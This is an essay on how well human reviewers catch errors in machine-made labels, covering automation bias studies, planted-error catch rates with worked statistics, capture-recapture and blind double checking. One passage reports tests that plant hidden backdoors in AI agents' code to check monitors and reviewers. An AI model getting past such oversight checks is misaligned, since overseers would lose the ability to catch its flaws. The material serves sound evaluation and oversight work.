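Wrong feedback did less damage in Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. They gave an answer, saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, then saw its diagnosis and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall, 9.6 among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers.

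When the AI was right, its feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 points among students and 14.7 among qualified radiographers. Yet the qualified radiographers reported changing their minds after the AI's diagnosis less often than the students did (19% of the time, against 33%). Perhaps they were better at choosing when to follow it. The evidence for this is weak, because the AI was wrong on only nine of the 21 examinations and the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants also gave their first answers about single images but their last about whole examinations. The losses were smaller than in Dratsch's experiment, but this does not show that answering first protects people, because Rainey and colleagues measured losses relative to unaided answers and used an AI that was right only 57% of the time.

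Experts may also respond differently when an AI misses a finding than when it raises a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on cancers the tool had missed. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% on healthy breasts the tool had wrongly flagged, so the readers correctly cleared more of these cases with the tool than without it.

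The tool displayed a suspicion score with each alarm, and a low score may have reassured the readers. On one healthy mammogram, it marked three areas with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on that mammogram when working alone, but only two did so with the tool. A labeler that marks dangerous content as safe could cause the same kind of miss, because it gives the reviewer nothing in particular to examine.

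### Teachers and a wrong mark

Grading essays is much closer to label review than reading scans is. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to each check a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 on one exercise in their own subject. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had.

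The teachers had a checklist showing which of the exercise's five answers were right. In one version four were right, so the work deserved an 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. In the other only one was right, so the work deserved a 2 and the proposed mark was too generous. Because the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, the experiment mainly tested whether teachers would overrule a visibly wrong mark, rather than their skill at grading.

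The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were, on average, from the fair mark. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off.

| Proposed mark | From a colleague | From an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

For harsh marks, the raw difference is 0.2 points, or about 14%. Adjusting for subject, county and teacher characteristics such as age, experience and usual leniency raises it to 0.3 points, the 22% that Goulas and colleagues report. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair mark, a difference of 0.3 points would mean one more teacher in ten kept a harsh mark when it came from an AI. For generous marks, the source of the mark made no significant difference.

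Most of the teachers' error does not depend on the AI label, since they were already 1.4 points off when a colleague had proposed the harsh mark. No teachers graded the work without a proposed mark, so the experiment cannot show how much of that error came from anchoring. Some teachers may have thought that four right answers out of five deserved something other than an 8, although the result held when Goulas and colleagues moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

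The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these comparisons are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Years of teaching made no significant difference.

These teachers were reluctant to let an AI grade, with an average willingness of −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. Megalokonomou said in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) that distrust had not made them more vigilant. But in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with a low opinion of AI caught more errors.

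Data from Goulas and colleagues only partly support their suggestion that a harsh mark makes an AI look competent. They attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able than a colleague, but teachers rated it as less able even when its mark was harsh. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying a mark they had already entered.

People defer to wrong advice from humans as well as from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

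### Screening abstracts

Researchers who write a systematic review first read the abstracts of hundreds or thousands of papers and label each paper relevant or irrelevant. AI systems increasingly propose these labels. The preprint *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested how such proposals affect the person who decides, in experiments with 977 people from three groups: Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees, and Western professionals.

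Each participant worked under one of three conditions, in which an AI recommended the abstracts, disapproved of them or gave no opinion. Everyone also saw some abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, some with a lesser one and some with none. Neither the AI's opinion nor the journal's standing determines whether a paper is relevant to the review, so someone who judged only the text would ignore both.

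The AI's opinion had a strong and consistent effect on decisions across the three groups. The journal's name had little effect, except that people wrongly included more irrelevant abstracts when they were shown with a prestigious name. So participants did not respond equally to every sign of authority. Because one condition had no AI opinion, the experiments also directly test whether decisions were causally independent of that opinion, unlike the experiments on mammogram suggestions and teachers' marks.

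Professionals were evidently still susceptible to automation bias, though a professional is not necessarily experienced at screening abstracts. In the MIT Solve experiment, where the experts did have relevant experience, Lane and colleagues also reported consistent effects for experts and non-experts.

In abstract screening, an AI can do more harm by wrongly advising against a paper than by wrongly recommending one. A paper that a reviewer wrongly excludes usually gets no further reading, whereas one wrongly included can still be removed when someone reads the full text.

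### When people trust a machine too little

People can also make the opposite error, choosing a human forecaster over an algorithm that predicts better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this tendency and found that it was especially strong after people had seen the algorithm perform, even if they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

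Algorithm aversion and automation bias can coexist because they usually concern different decisions. Dietvorst's forecasters chose whom to rely on, whereas label reviewers seldom choose the labeler and must judge one plausible label already on the screen. The Greek teachers could therefore be reluctant to let an AI grade and still leave its mark unchanged. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) also reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, as they can in an accept-or-correct workflow.

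The type of task matters too. According to the meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), people favour AI when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, by about half a standard deviation. This suggests that reviewers would be more averse to AI when comparing letters of condolence than when checking emissions figures. Another meta-analysis, by Li, describes the general reluctance to accept AI as small and decreasing.

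Experts notice more of a labeler's mistakes, so they may be more likely to lose confidence in it, particularly if they find out afterwards who was right. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Sánchez describes a similar result in a trial with 50 physicians, who scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions, but the trial did not test this, and some may have asked the model poor questions.

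Agarwal's radiologists also mistakenly treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds of disease and moves to 3 to 1 after seeing a shadow on a scan, and the AI also arrives at 3 to 1. If the two judgments were independent, the combined odds would be 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. If both rest entirely on the same shadow, the odds are still 3 to 1, or 75%. An expert can therefore be too confident when the AI agrees, even while giving it too little weight when it disagrees.

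Ignoring a more accurate machine labeler makes the final labels worse but does not distort a measurement of the machine's accuracy. However, a reviewer who has come to suspect every label may distort that measurement by flagging correct labels that they would have chosen themselves without seeing the machine's label.

### Recognizing an error and overruling the machine

Reviewers who reach the right judgment may not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories and recommended next steps for each patient. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they changed their recommendation to follow the estimate. They chose a wrong category but the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations. More training in reading mammograms would probably not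 have prevented the changed recommendations, since the trainees had already read those mammograms correctly.

People defer to a machine's judgment for various reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees who changed a category after seeing the AI's output sometimes said that it showed something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. Two of the radiologists in Kim's experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up the tool's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Label reviewers whose employer scores them on agreement with the machine have a similar reason to accept a doubtful label.

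Expertise is therefore worth paying for when reviewers miss errors because they cannot recognize them. An accountant would probably have caught many of the rule violations that Beck's crowdworkers accepted. Experts also need the machine's help less, which may be why the most experienced radiologists in Kim's experiment could disregard its false alarms. But the teachers could easily have worked out the fair mark and still left many wrong marks partly or wholly uncorrected, so a developer cannot use a reviewer's qualifications, or even their accuracy when working alone, to predict how often they will overrule the machine's label.

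## How can a reviewer's catch rate be measured with planted errors?

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers overrule wrong labels is to plant known errors among the labels under review and count how many the reviewers flag. The developer can then count exactly how many planted errors the reviewers missed, which isn't possible for the labeler's own errors because nobody knows how many of those went unnoticed.

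The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose items with secure answers, such as facts that anyone can look up or cases that several careful people have settled without seeing the machine's label. The opening date of the Suez Canal qualifies, but a choice between two good letters of condolence does not.
2. Give some of these items a wrong label of a kind that the labeler really produces, with a rationale if reviewers normally see one. Leave the right label on the others, so that they can measure the false-flag rate.
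3. Mix all of them, unmarked and in random positions, among the ordinary labels.
4. Record which labels the reviewers flag, and have someone confirm the flags on ordinary labels.
5. Divide the number of flagged planted errors by the number planted. This is the catch rate, and it needs a confidence interval.
6. Restore the right labels before anyone uses the batch.

In a class exercise in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, programmers insert 100 faults into a piece of software, and testing finds 73 of them along with 219 real faults. If testing finds real faults at the same rate as inserted ones, the software had 300 real faults (219 ÷ 0.73), and 81 remain. The 27 inserted faults that testing missed also remain until someone removes them, and this last step is easy to forget.

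### A worked example

In the example of the compromised labeler, a team of reviewers checks 3,000 labels, of which 60 are planted errors. They flag 42 of the 60, a catch rate of 70%. They also flag 30 of the labeler's own errors. If they catch those errors at the same rate, the labeler made about 43, and the reviewers missed 13 of them.

With only 60 planted errors, the 70% is uncertain. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval. If reviewers flag *k* of *n* planted errors, its two ends are

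[*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] ÷ (*n* + *z*²),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 42 out of 60, the interval runs from 57.5% to 80.1%. Dividing 30 by each end gives a range of 37 to 52 real errors, so the reviewers missed somewhere between 7 and 22.

Even this range is too narrow, because it ignores chance variation in the 30 caught errors. Reviewers with a true catch rate of exactly 70% could catch about 24 to 36 of 43 errors by chance. Allowing for this variation as well as the uncertainty in the catch rate widens the range to roughly 33 to 55 real errors. Planting four times as many errors would halve the width of the interval for the catch rate, but it would not reduce the chance variation in how many real errors reviewers catch.

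Estimates for individual reviewers are much less precise. If six reviewers each see ten of the planted errors and one of them catches seven, the confidence interval for that person's catch rate runs from 40% to 89%.

### Software, airports and crowdsourcing

Programmers planted errors long before the method was needed for machine labels. According to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, H. D. Mills first suggested inserting known bugs into a program to estimate how many unknown ones it contained. The idea came from wildlife research, where biologists mark some of the fish in a lake and count how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. The report deals only with the accuracy of the estimates and assumes that the process basically works, which it describes as a "rash assumption". It does not address whether programmers search harder when they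 know about planted bugs.

Airports plant errors partly to improve performance. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise hardly ever see one, and people miss a larger share of rare targets. Many countries require the technique, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

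*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) has the largest data set, with 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The target was to plant a threat in 2.9% of bags. Screeners detected fewer than 90% of the planted threats in the first two and a half years, and their detection rate rose over the four years.

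The rise might mean that planting improves detection, but experience, training and better hiring could also explain it. So could familiarity with the planted images, because each type of machine drew on only about 1,000 threat images. No group worked without planted images, so the data cannot separate these causes. Laboratory experiments with inserted targets have given mixed results.

There is better evidence that scores on planted threats reflect how well screeners detect real ones. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on these tests. The odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high when a screener's score was one standard deviation higher. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images.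 Buser and colleagues therefore warn against expecting a screener who detects 90% of planted threats to detect 90% of real ones. Scores on planted errors may be more reliable for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many errors they missed.

Companies screen crowdworkers with known-answer items called gold questions. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) lists them among the existing ways of dealing with biased labels. Excluding weak workers raises the average quality of the labels but doesn't improve any individual worker's labeling.

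Known-answer items can, however, change the answers that follow them. In experiments by Toker and colleagues, 1,640 people scored customer reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). A run of extreme reviews at the start can skew people's reference point for later scores. When people began with three carefully chosen reviews, which gave them a more balanced reference point, their average error on the next 15 was substantially lower than when they began with three random reviews or none. In the same way, a planted score of 9 for a terrible essay might raise the scores a reviewer gives to the next few essays, and restoring the right label afterwards would not correct those scores.

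A gold question usually shows the item without a machine label, so it measures how well people judge alone. Their catch rate can be very different. The expert in the earlier example who copies half the machine's labels would pass nearly every gold question but miss more than half of the planted errors.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the evaluation organization Apollo Research recommend that companies building the most advanced AI models test their reviewers by planting flaws in the work of AI agents, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor. Apollo has run tests of this kind on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. By contrast, US law already requires clinical laboratories to process samples whose known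 results are hidden from them.

One proposed measure is the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitor and the human reviewers. This figure is useful to a regulator, but the reviewers' catch rate can't be calculated from it alone. If 63% of flaws are caught overall, the monitor may have flagged 90% and the reviewers recognized 70% of those, or the monitor may have flagged 70% and the reviewers recognized 90% of those. To measure the reviewers' catch rate, the developer has to plant flaws directly among the cases the reviewers read.

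### Are planted errors as hard to catch as real ones?

The estimate of 43 real errors assumes that reviewers catch real and planted errors equally often. At airports, planted threats seem to be easier to catch than real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 screeners search images that included 600 planted threats. Screeners more easily detected threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them, which occur in about one in six planted images at the airport. Threats that seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, were no easier to detect, perhaps because people notice this only after finding the threat.

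The odd angles had little effect overall. Without them, screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. The choice of bag mattered more. Leaving out the simplest bags, which a terrorist would presumably avoid in favor of cluttered ones, lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

A planted label with unusual formatting can catch the reviewer's eye before they have read anything. But matching the formatting of the other labels does not help much if the developer plants errors only in short, simple items.

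It is also hard to invent difficult errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems that review research by planting errors in ten psychology papers. The systems found the first set far too easily. To make harder errors, Litvak deleted necessary information as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. In the final set of 100, the best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all deletions, so a test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness.

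*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives another reason to expect invented errors to be too easy to catch. Training on human feedback rewards a model for work that looks correct to people, so its remaining errors may be hard for people to see and may not resemble human mistakes. A developer can reduce this problem by planting the labeler's own confirmed errors from earlier batches, with their original rationales. These errors are realistic, but they may still be easier to catch than the ones nobody has found, because someone has already caught them.

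The mix of planted errors also affects the estimate. For emissions figures, Beck and colleagues found catch rates of 82% for simple slips and 31% for broken accounting rules. If equal numbers of both types were planted, the overall catch rate would be 56.5%. If reviewers with these rates then flagged 12 real slips and 18 real rule violations, dividing the total by the overall rate would give an estimate of 53 real errors (30 ÷ 0.565). Using the rate for each type separately would give about 15 slips (12 ÷ 0.82) and 58 rule violations (18 ÷ 0.31), or 73 errors in total.

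Measuring a separate catch rate for each type of error requires many more planted errors. If reviewers catch 9 of 30 planted rule violations, the Wilson interval for that type is 17% to 48%, so if they catch 18 real violations, the batch could contain anywhere from 38 to 108. The correction also fails for any type that nobody catches. Litvak considers using catch rates this way to estimate how common each type of error is in published papers, and concludes that it probably won't work yet for this reason.

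### Recognition, prevalence and wrong answer keys

Reviewers may learn to recognize planted errors, which would inflate the measured catch rate. If they recognize a quarter of the planted errors as tests and catch half of all other errors, planted or real, the measured catch rate is 62.5%. A developer who used that rate after reviewers caught 30 real errors would estimate that there were 48 in total, when there were actually 60. The developer should therefore show each planted error to a reviewer only once, and can test whether the planted errors are recognizable by asking a few people to pick them out from a mixture of planted and real ones.

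It seems safer to wait until reviewers finish a batch before telling them which planted errors they caught. Buser and colleagues warn that baggage screeners who see threats only in planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it planted nothing there. Reviewers who get immediate feedback could likewise assume that a suspicious label is correct because it wasn't planted.

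Pistillo and colleagues expect tests with planted flaws to overstate real detection because people behave differently when they suspect a test. But if reviewers know that a batch contains planted errors and cannot identify them, they will check every label more carefully, and the measured rate will still apply to the real errors in that batch. The rate would be too high for a batch that they believed contained no planted errors.

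Planting also makes errors more common, which by itself can raise the catch rate. In the worked example, about 1.5% of the ordinary labels are wrong, but planted errors raise the share to 3.4% of the whole batch. For the ideal observer with a sensitivity of 2 from the discussion of rare errors, this would raise the catch rate from about 13% to 25%. Real people adjust in the same direction, but less. The higher rate is correct for that batch, because reviewers apply the same standard to every label in it. A developer who planted errors in one week and used that week's rate for the rest of the year would underestimate how many errors got through. Planting errors at a steady rate avoids this and keeps any improvement in detection.

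A wrong answer key makes the measured catch rate too low, the opposite of the effect of easy errors. If 6 of the 60 planted labels are actually right and reviewers accept them, their 42 flags come from only 54 real errors. The true catch rate is then 78% rather than 70%, and the batch contained about 39 of the labeler's own errors instead of 43. Litvak checked only some of the 100 planted errors by hand and acknowledges some unease about the rest.

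Developers can keep the answer key reliable by planting only errors that everyone agrees on, but such errors are usually also the easiest to catch. This is an especially serious problem for preference labels, because the close comparisons that a labeler is most likely to get wrong have no answer certain enough to make a planted label clearly an error.

### Bonuses and individual scores

Planting errors also makes the bonus scheme of Yin and colleagues affordable, because the bonus does not have to grow as the labeler improves. If 2% of the labels are planted errors, as in the worked example, and each check costs the reviewer $0.05, the bonus would be just over $2.50 per planted error caught, or about $150 for the batch if reviewers caught all 60.

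Bonuses for catching planted errors would also come more regularly than large bonuses for rare real errors. Few people would probably work carefully for a large bonus if they doubted that any errors were left. A program can award the bonuses for planted errors without anyone judging whether the flag was right. The scheme fails if reviewers can recognize the planted errors, since they could then collect the bonuses without checking anything else.

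Some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores on planted images, and the European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold. Such decisions need more data than a bonus for each error, which evens out over time. Buser and colleagues measured how consistently the scores distinguished one screener from another. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance, and it should be at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

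*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, and the formula implies that 0.8 required 159. By the last half-year, 0.8 required 324 images, and more than 80% of the screeners had seen fewer than that. More screeners were scoring close to 100%, so their scores were more alike and it took more images to tell them apart.

Over the four years, an average of 214 images was needed for a reliability of 0.8. If label reviewers varied as much as these screeners, a developer who planted errors in 2% of labels would need about 10,700 labels from each reviewer before using the scores to dismiss anyone. Replacing the easiest planted errors would reduce this number.

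### Two reviewers and no planted errors

A developer can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* credits this version to M. Hyman, who proposed having two programmers debug the same program separately. If one reviewer finds *n*₁ errors, another finds *n*₂, and *m* errors appear on both lists, the capture–recapture estimate of the total is

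*n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

Say the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 28, and 21 are the same. The second reviewer caught 21 of the first one's 30 errors, or 70%. If that is the second reviewer's catch rate for all errors, the 28 they found imply a total of 40. Together the two found 37 different errors, so three should remain. The first reviewer's list is used in place of planted errors, and because its errors are real, the developer does not have to make them realistic.

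The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. In the report's example, a program has 100 bugs, and two people find 20 and 25 of them. An overlap of five gives the right total, but an overlap of four gives 125 and an overlap of six gives 83. The report also examines a modified formula,

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1,

which still produces a number when the lists have nothing in common.

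More data cannot correct for shared blind spots. If the batch in the example contained another 20 errors that broke an obscure rule neither reviewer knew, both lists and their overlap would be the same. The estimate would still be 40 when the true total was 60, and the developer would expect three missed errors instead of the actual 23. According to the report, when some bugs are hard for everyone to find, the formula in effect counts only the easier ones.

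The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer mostly checks dates and the other mostly checks names, the small overlap makes the total look larger than it is. With machine labels, the estimate seems more likely to be too low. Two reviewers who never talk to each other may still both accept a wrong label because they read the same plausible rationale.

The developer can plant a few errors of the kinds that both reviewers might miss to check whether the estimate leaves those kinds out, but has to think of those kinds first.

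## Does labeling blind restore independence?

Blind relabeling hides the machine's rationale as well as its label, so the rationale cannot mislead both reviewers. An adjudicator, usually someone with more time or expertise, settles any disagreements with the machine.

### Dependent and independent verification

Long before AI labelers existed, national statistics offices had to decide whether to show reviewers the first label. Census coders read written answers such as "brain surgeon" and assign each one a number from a list of occupations, and other people then check the numbers. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes two ways to check them. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first coder's number and changes it if it seems wrong. In independent verification, one or more people code the same answer without seeing that number, and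 a rule such as a majority vote determines the final number.

Statistics Sweden often assumed that half of all wrong codes survived a dependent check. In a study of the 1965 census, three skilled coders independently recoded a sample, and their majority choice served as the right answer. Dependent checking cut the errors from 19 to 9 in about 1,150 codes for a person's relationship to the head of the household, which was easy to code. For industry, which was harder, it cut the errors only from 80 to 53 in about 550 codes. Lyberg warns that the study probably makes the checkers look worse than they were, because a code could count as wrong even if one of the three skilled coders had also chosen it.

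Other offices had similar results. *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (Harris) reports that dependent checkers at the US National Center for Health Statistics sometimes accepted as many as 70% of wrong codes but hardly ever changed a right one. In experiments described in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012), checkers who saw the code missed at least half of the errors. The codes came from other people, so reviewers can let wrong answers through without believing that machines are superior.

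Harris also calculated how this affects sample approval. Suppose a batch passes if no more than seven of 90 sampled codes are flagged as wrong. A batch with 14% of its codes wrong would pass 5% of the time with a perfect checker and 71% of the time with a checker who misses half the errors.

Independent coding did much better than dependent checking. In a study of causes of death, three people coded each record independently. Their code was right 98.5% of the time when all three agreed and just under 80% of the time when only two did. Overall, the majority code was right in about 97% of cases. These figures come from different records than the dependent checks, so they do not give the exact difference in error detection.

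By 1986, independent verification had largely replaced dependent verification at Statistics Sweden. Svensson's *Coding of survey responses* describes a routine the office was introducing in 2011, in which a second person independently codes at least 5% of records and someone else reconciles the differences. The routine also covers codes that a computer assigned from a dictionary, which makes it a direct forerunner of blind checks on AI labels.

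### Seeing the other answer before or after

Breast screening is a closer comparison. Two people normally read each mammogram, and hospitals differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the screening of 1.1 million women in England. Among women at their first screening whom the first reader had recalled for more tests, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of cases when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. Hiding the decision made no difference when the first reader had cleared the woman.

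A gap of five points is small compared with the effects of AI suggestions on crowdworkers. It still matters because disagreements went to arbitration and many agreements did not, so a second reader who went along with a recall could keep the case from being reviewed further. However, the comparison was not randomized. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. The blinding cannot have caused that, so the screening centres must have differed in other ways.

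Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference between blinded and unblinded reading in the number of cancers detected. They cite a Dutch study of a programme without arbitration, in which sensitivity was 83% with blinded double reading and 76% with unblinded double reading. Blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists decide which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw an AI's answers from the start, and the other saw them only after entering their own. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and seldom changed their answers after seeing the AI's. They took no longer than the other group. For findings that could threaten the animal's life, the order made very little difference.

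The AI's early influence helped the radiologists only marginally, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also adopted its mistakes.

The answer form in this experiment also shows that a blind task can contain its own anchor. Every finding was preset to "no". Only about 7% of the findings were present, so a reviewer who left the form untouched would have been right about 93% of the time and would have agreed with any AI that rarely reported a finding. A blank form that requires an answer for each finding avoids this problem.

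### What people and machines still get wrong together

Hiding the machine's label from reviewers keeps it from influencing their judgment, provided that nothing else reveals it. Their errors may still not be statistically independent of the machine's, because both may make mistakes on the same hard items.

For labels with two possible values, let *m* be the share of items the machine gets wrong, *h* the share the person gets wrong, and *b* the share both get wrong. Then

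disagreement rate = *m* + *h* − 2*b*.

If the machine's and the person's mistakes are statistically independent, the share of items they both get wrong is the product of their error rates. A machine that is wrong on 5% of items and a person who is wrong on 15% will then both be wrong on 0.75% and disagree on 18.5%. If difficult items mislead both of them, they might both be wrong on 3% and disagree on only 14%. The person then misses three out of every five machine errors, even without seeing the machine's labels. A low disagreement rate could reflect either shared mistakes or an accurate machine.

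The medical coders in Harris's study made many more shared mistakes than chance would produce. If each had been wrong on as many as 10% of codes and their mistakes had been independent, all three would have been wrong about once in a thousand cases, but 1.5% of their unanimous codes were wrong.

Labelers can make the same error because they misread a guideline or because the guideline is incomplete. In an example Lyberg takes from Harris, one instruction is to enter code 111 for a certain diagnosis, and a later one is to change 111 to 123 if a second diagnosis is also present. Two coders who stop at the first instruction will outvote a careful colleague, who is then charged with an error. US health officials tested whether poor coders generally harmed the records of good ones and found that they did not, but Lyberg thinks it must happen occasionally. An AI labeler whose prompt omits the second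 instruction would also agree with the careless coders.

People and machines can also correctly follow a bad guideline. *WhoSaidIt*, a project at the language-learning company Duolingo, cited the experiments by Choi and Schroeder and, to prevent anchoring, showed annotators a model's output only after they had made their first judgment. But experts had developed the detailed guidelines with GPT-4o, which had summarized patterns in earlier labels, and the project then put the same rules into the prompts of the models it tested.

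One of these rules was not to infer a speaker's gender from their partner's gender. Annotators had previously differed on such cases, and in English and Chinese the revised gender labels agreed with the old ones hardly better than chance (a kappa below 0.1). The rule may well be sensible, but the blind annotators and the models would agree with each other when they applied it even if it were not.

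The detailed rules had a large effect on agreement. When the project removed them from the prompt, GPT-4.1's F1 for identifying speakers who eat meat fell from .86 to .52. Shared rules are necessary because they define what the label means, but agreement between people and models that follow them cannot show that the rules are right. *WhoSaidIt* acknowledges that using a model in this way may have moved the labels towards the model's interpretation of the categories.

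### How the machine's label gets back in

The way a sample is selected can reveal the machine's label before the reviewer opens an item. If a queue contains only answers that the machine marked unsafe, any reviewer who knows this also knows the label on every item. A queue of items on which the machine had low confidence reveals less, but it misrepresents the batch.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels have low confidence, and 20% of those and 2% of the other 9,000 are wrong. An auditor who samples only the low-confidence labels will report an error rate of 20%, when the overall rate is 3.8%, and will never see 180 of the 380 errors. Sampling from both groups and weighting the results by group size solves this. *WhoSaidIt* oversampled items on which a model disagreed with earlier annotations, and it warns readers not to treat the result as an unbiased sample.

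Selecting items by confidence is a reasonable way to improve labels cheaply. In a study of satellite images, Beck found that using a language model's own reported uncertainty reduced the need for expert annotators while largely preserving quality. But an auditor still needs a random sample of the confident labels.

Software does not always enforce blinding. In the English screening programme, the system could replace the first reader's decision with the word "Entered", but the second reader could switch this off, and the decision also appeared in the paper notes. Statistics Sweden built its own coding tool partly because no existing one had the functions it needed for independent checking. The tool can give coders, checkers and reconcilers different access rights.

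A blind reviewer's work can be wasted if the adjudicator knows which label is the machine's. In the earlier example, the machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 labels and the independent reviewer is right 85% of the time. They disagree on about 185 items, including 42 or 43 of the machine's errors. An adjudicator who accepts the machine's label in half of these disputes without checking will catch at most about 21 of those errors.

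Favoring the human's label distorts the count in the other direction. *WhoSaidIt* kept the annotator's label in ambiguous cases unless there was clear evidence against it. In the example, about 142 disagreements are the reviewer's own mistakes. If the evidence is clear in 80% of those, the other 28 count as machine errors, and the audit reports about 71 instead of 50.

The simplest precaution is to show the adjudicator both labels in random order, without their sources or rationales. This removes useful information, since the machine is right in 77% of these disputes, but an adjudicator who uses that information assumes part of what the audit is supposed to find out.

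**Revised answers.** Some tools reveal the machine's label after the reviewer has answered, then let the reviewer change the answer. The first answer is blind, but an auditor can use it only if the tool saves it. If the reviewer in the example switches to the machine's label in half of the disagreements and the tool saves only the final answers, about 92 disagreements will remain. This reviewer's own errors would have produced 150 even with a perfect machine, so an auditor who corrects for the reviewer's known error rate will calculate a negative number of machine errors. The veterinary radiologists rarely revised their answers, but participants in other experiments often did.

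### Reviewers who ask a chatbot

A reviewer who can't see the machine label can still ask a chatbot for a label and submit it as their own. If the chatbot is the model that produced the machine label, or makes similar mistakes, the reviewer's label isn't independent, and the developer may never find out.

Estimates of how often crowdworkers use language models vary widely. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to summarize scientific abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% had used a language model. The task made using one especially tempting, because summarizing is tedious and chatbots do it easily. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a follow-up on the research platform Prolific, found that 53% of workers copied and pasted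 text, compared with 89% in the earlier study.

In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same survey to workers on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They suspected fewer than 10% of the Prolific workers and more than 80% of the Mechanical Turk workers of using a language model for at least one written answer. All the workers had approval rates above 98%, so a high approval rate offered little protection. They suspected none of the 50 Prolific workers whom they had asked not to use AI, but the comparison group had only a handful of suspected cases. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data.

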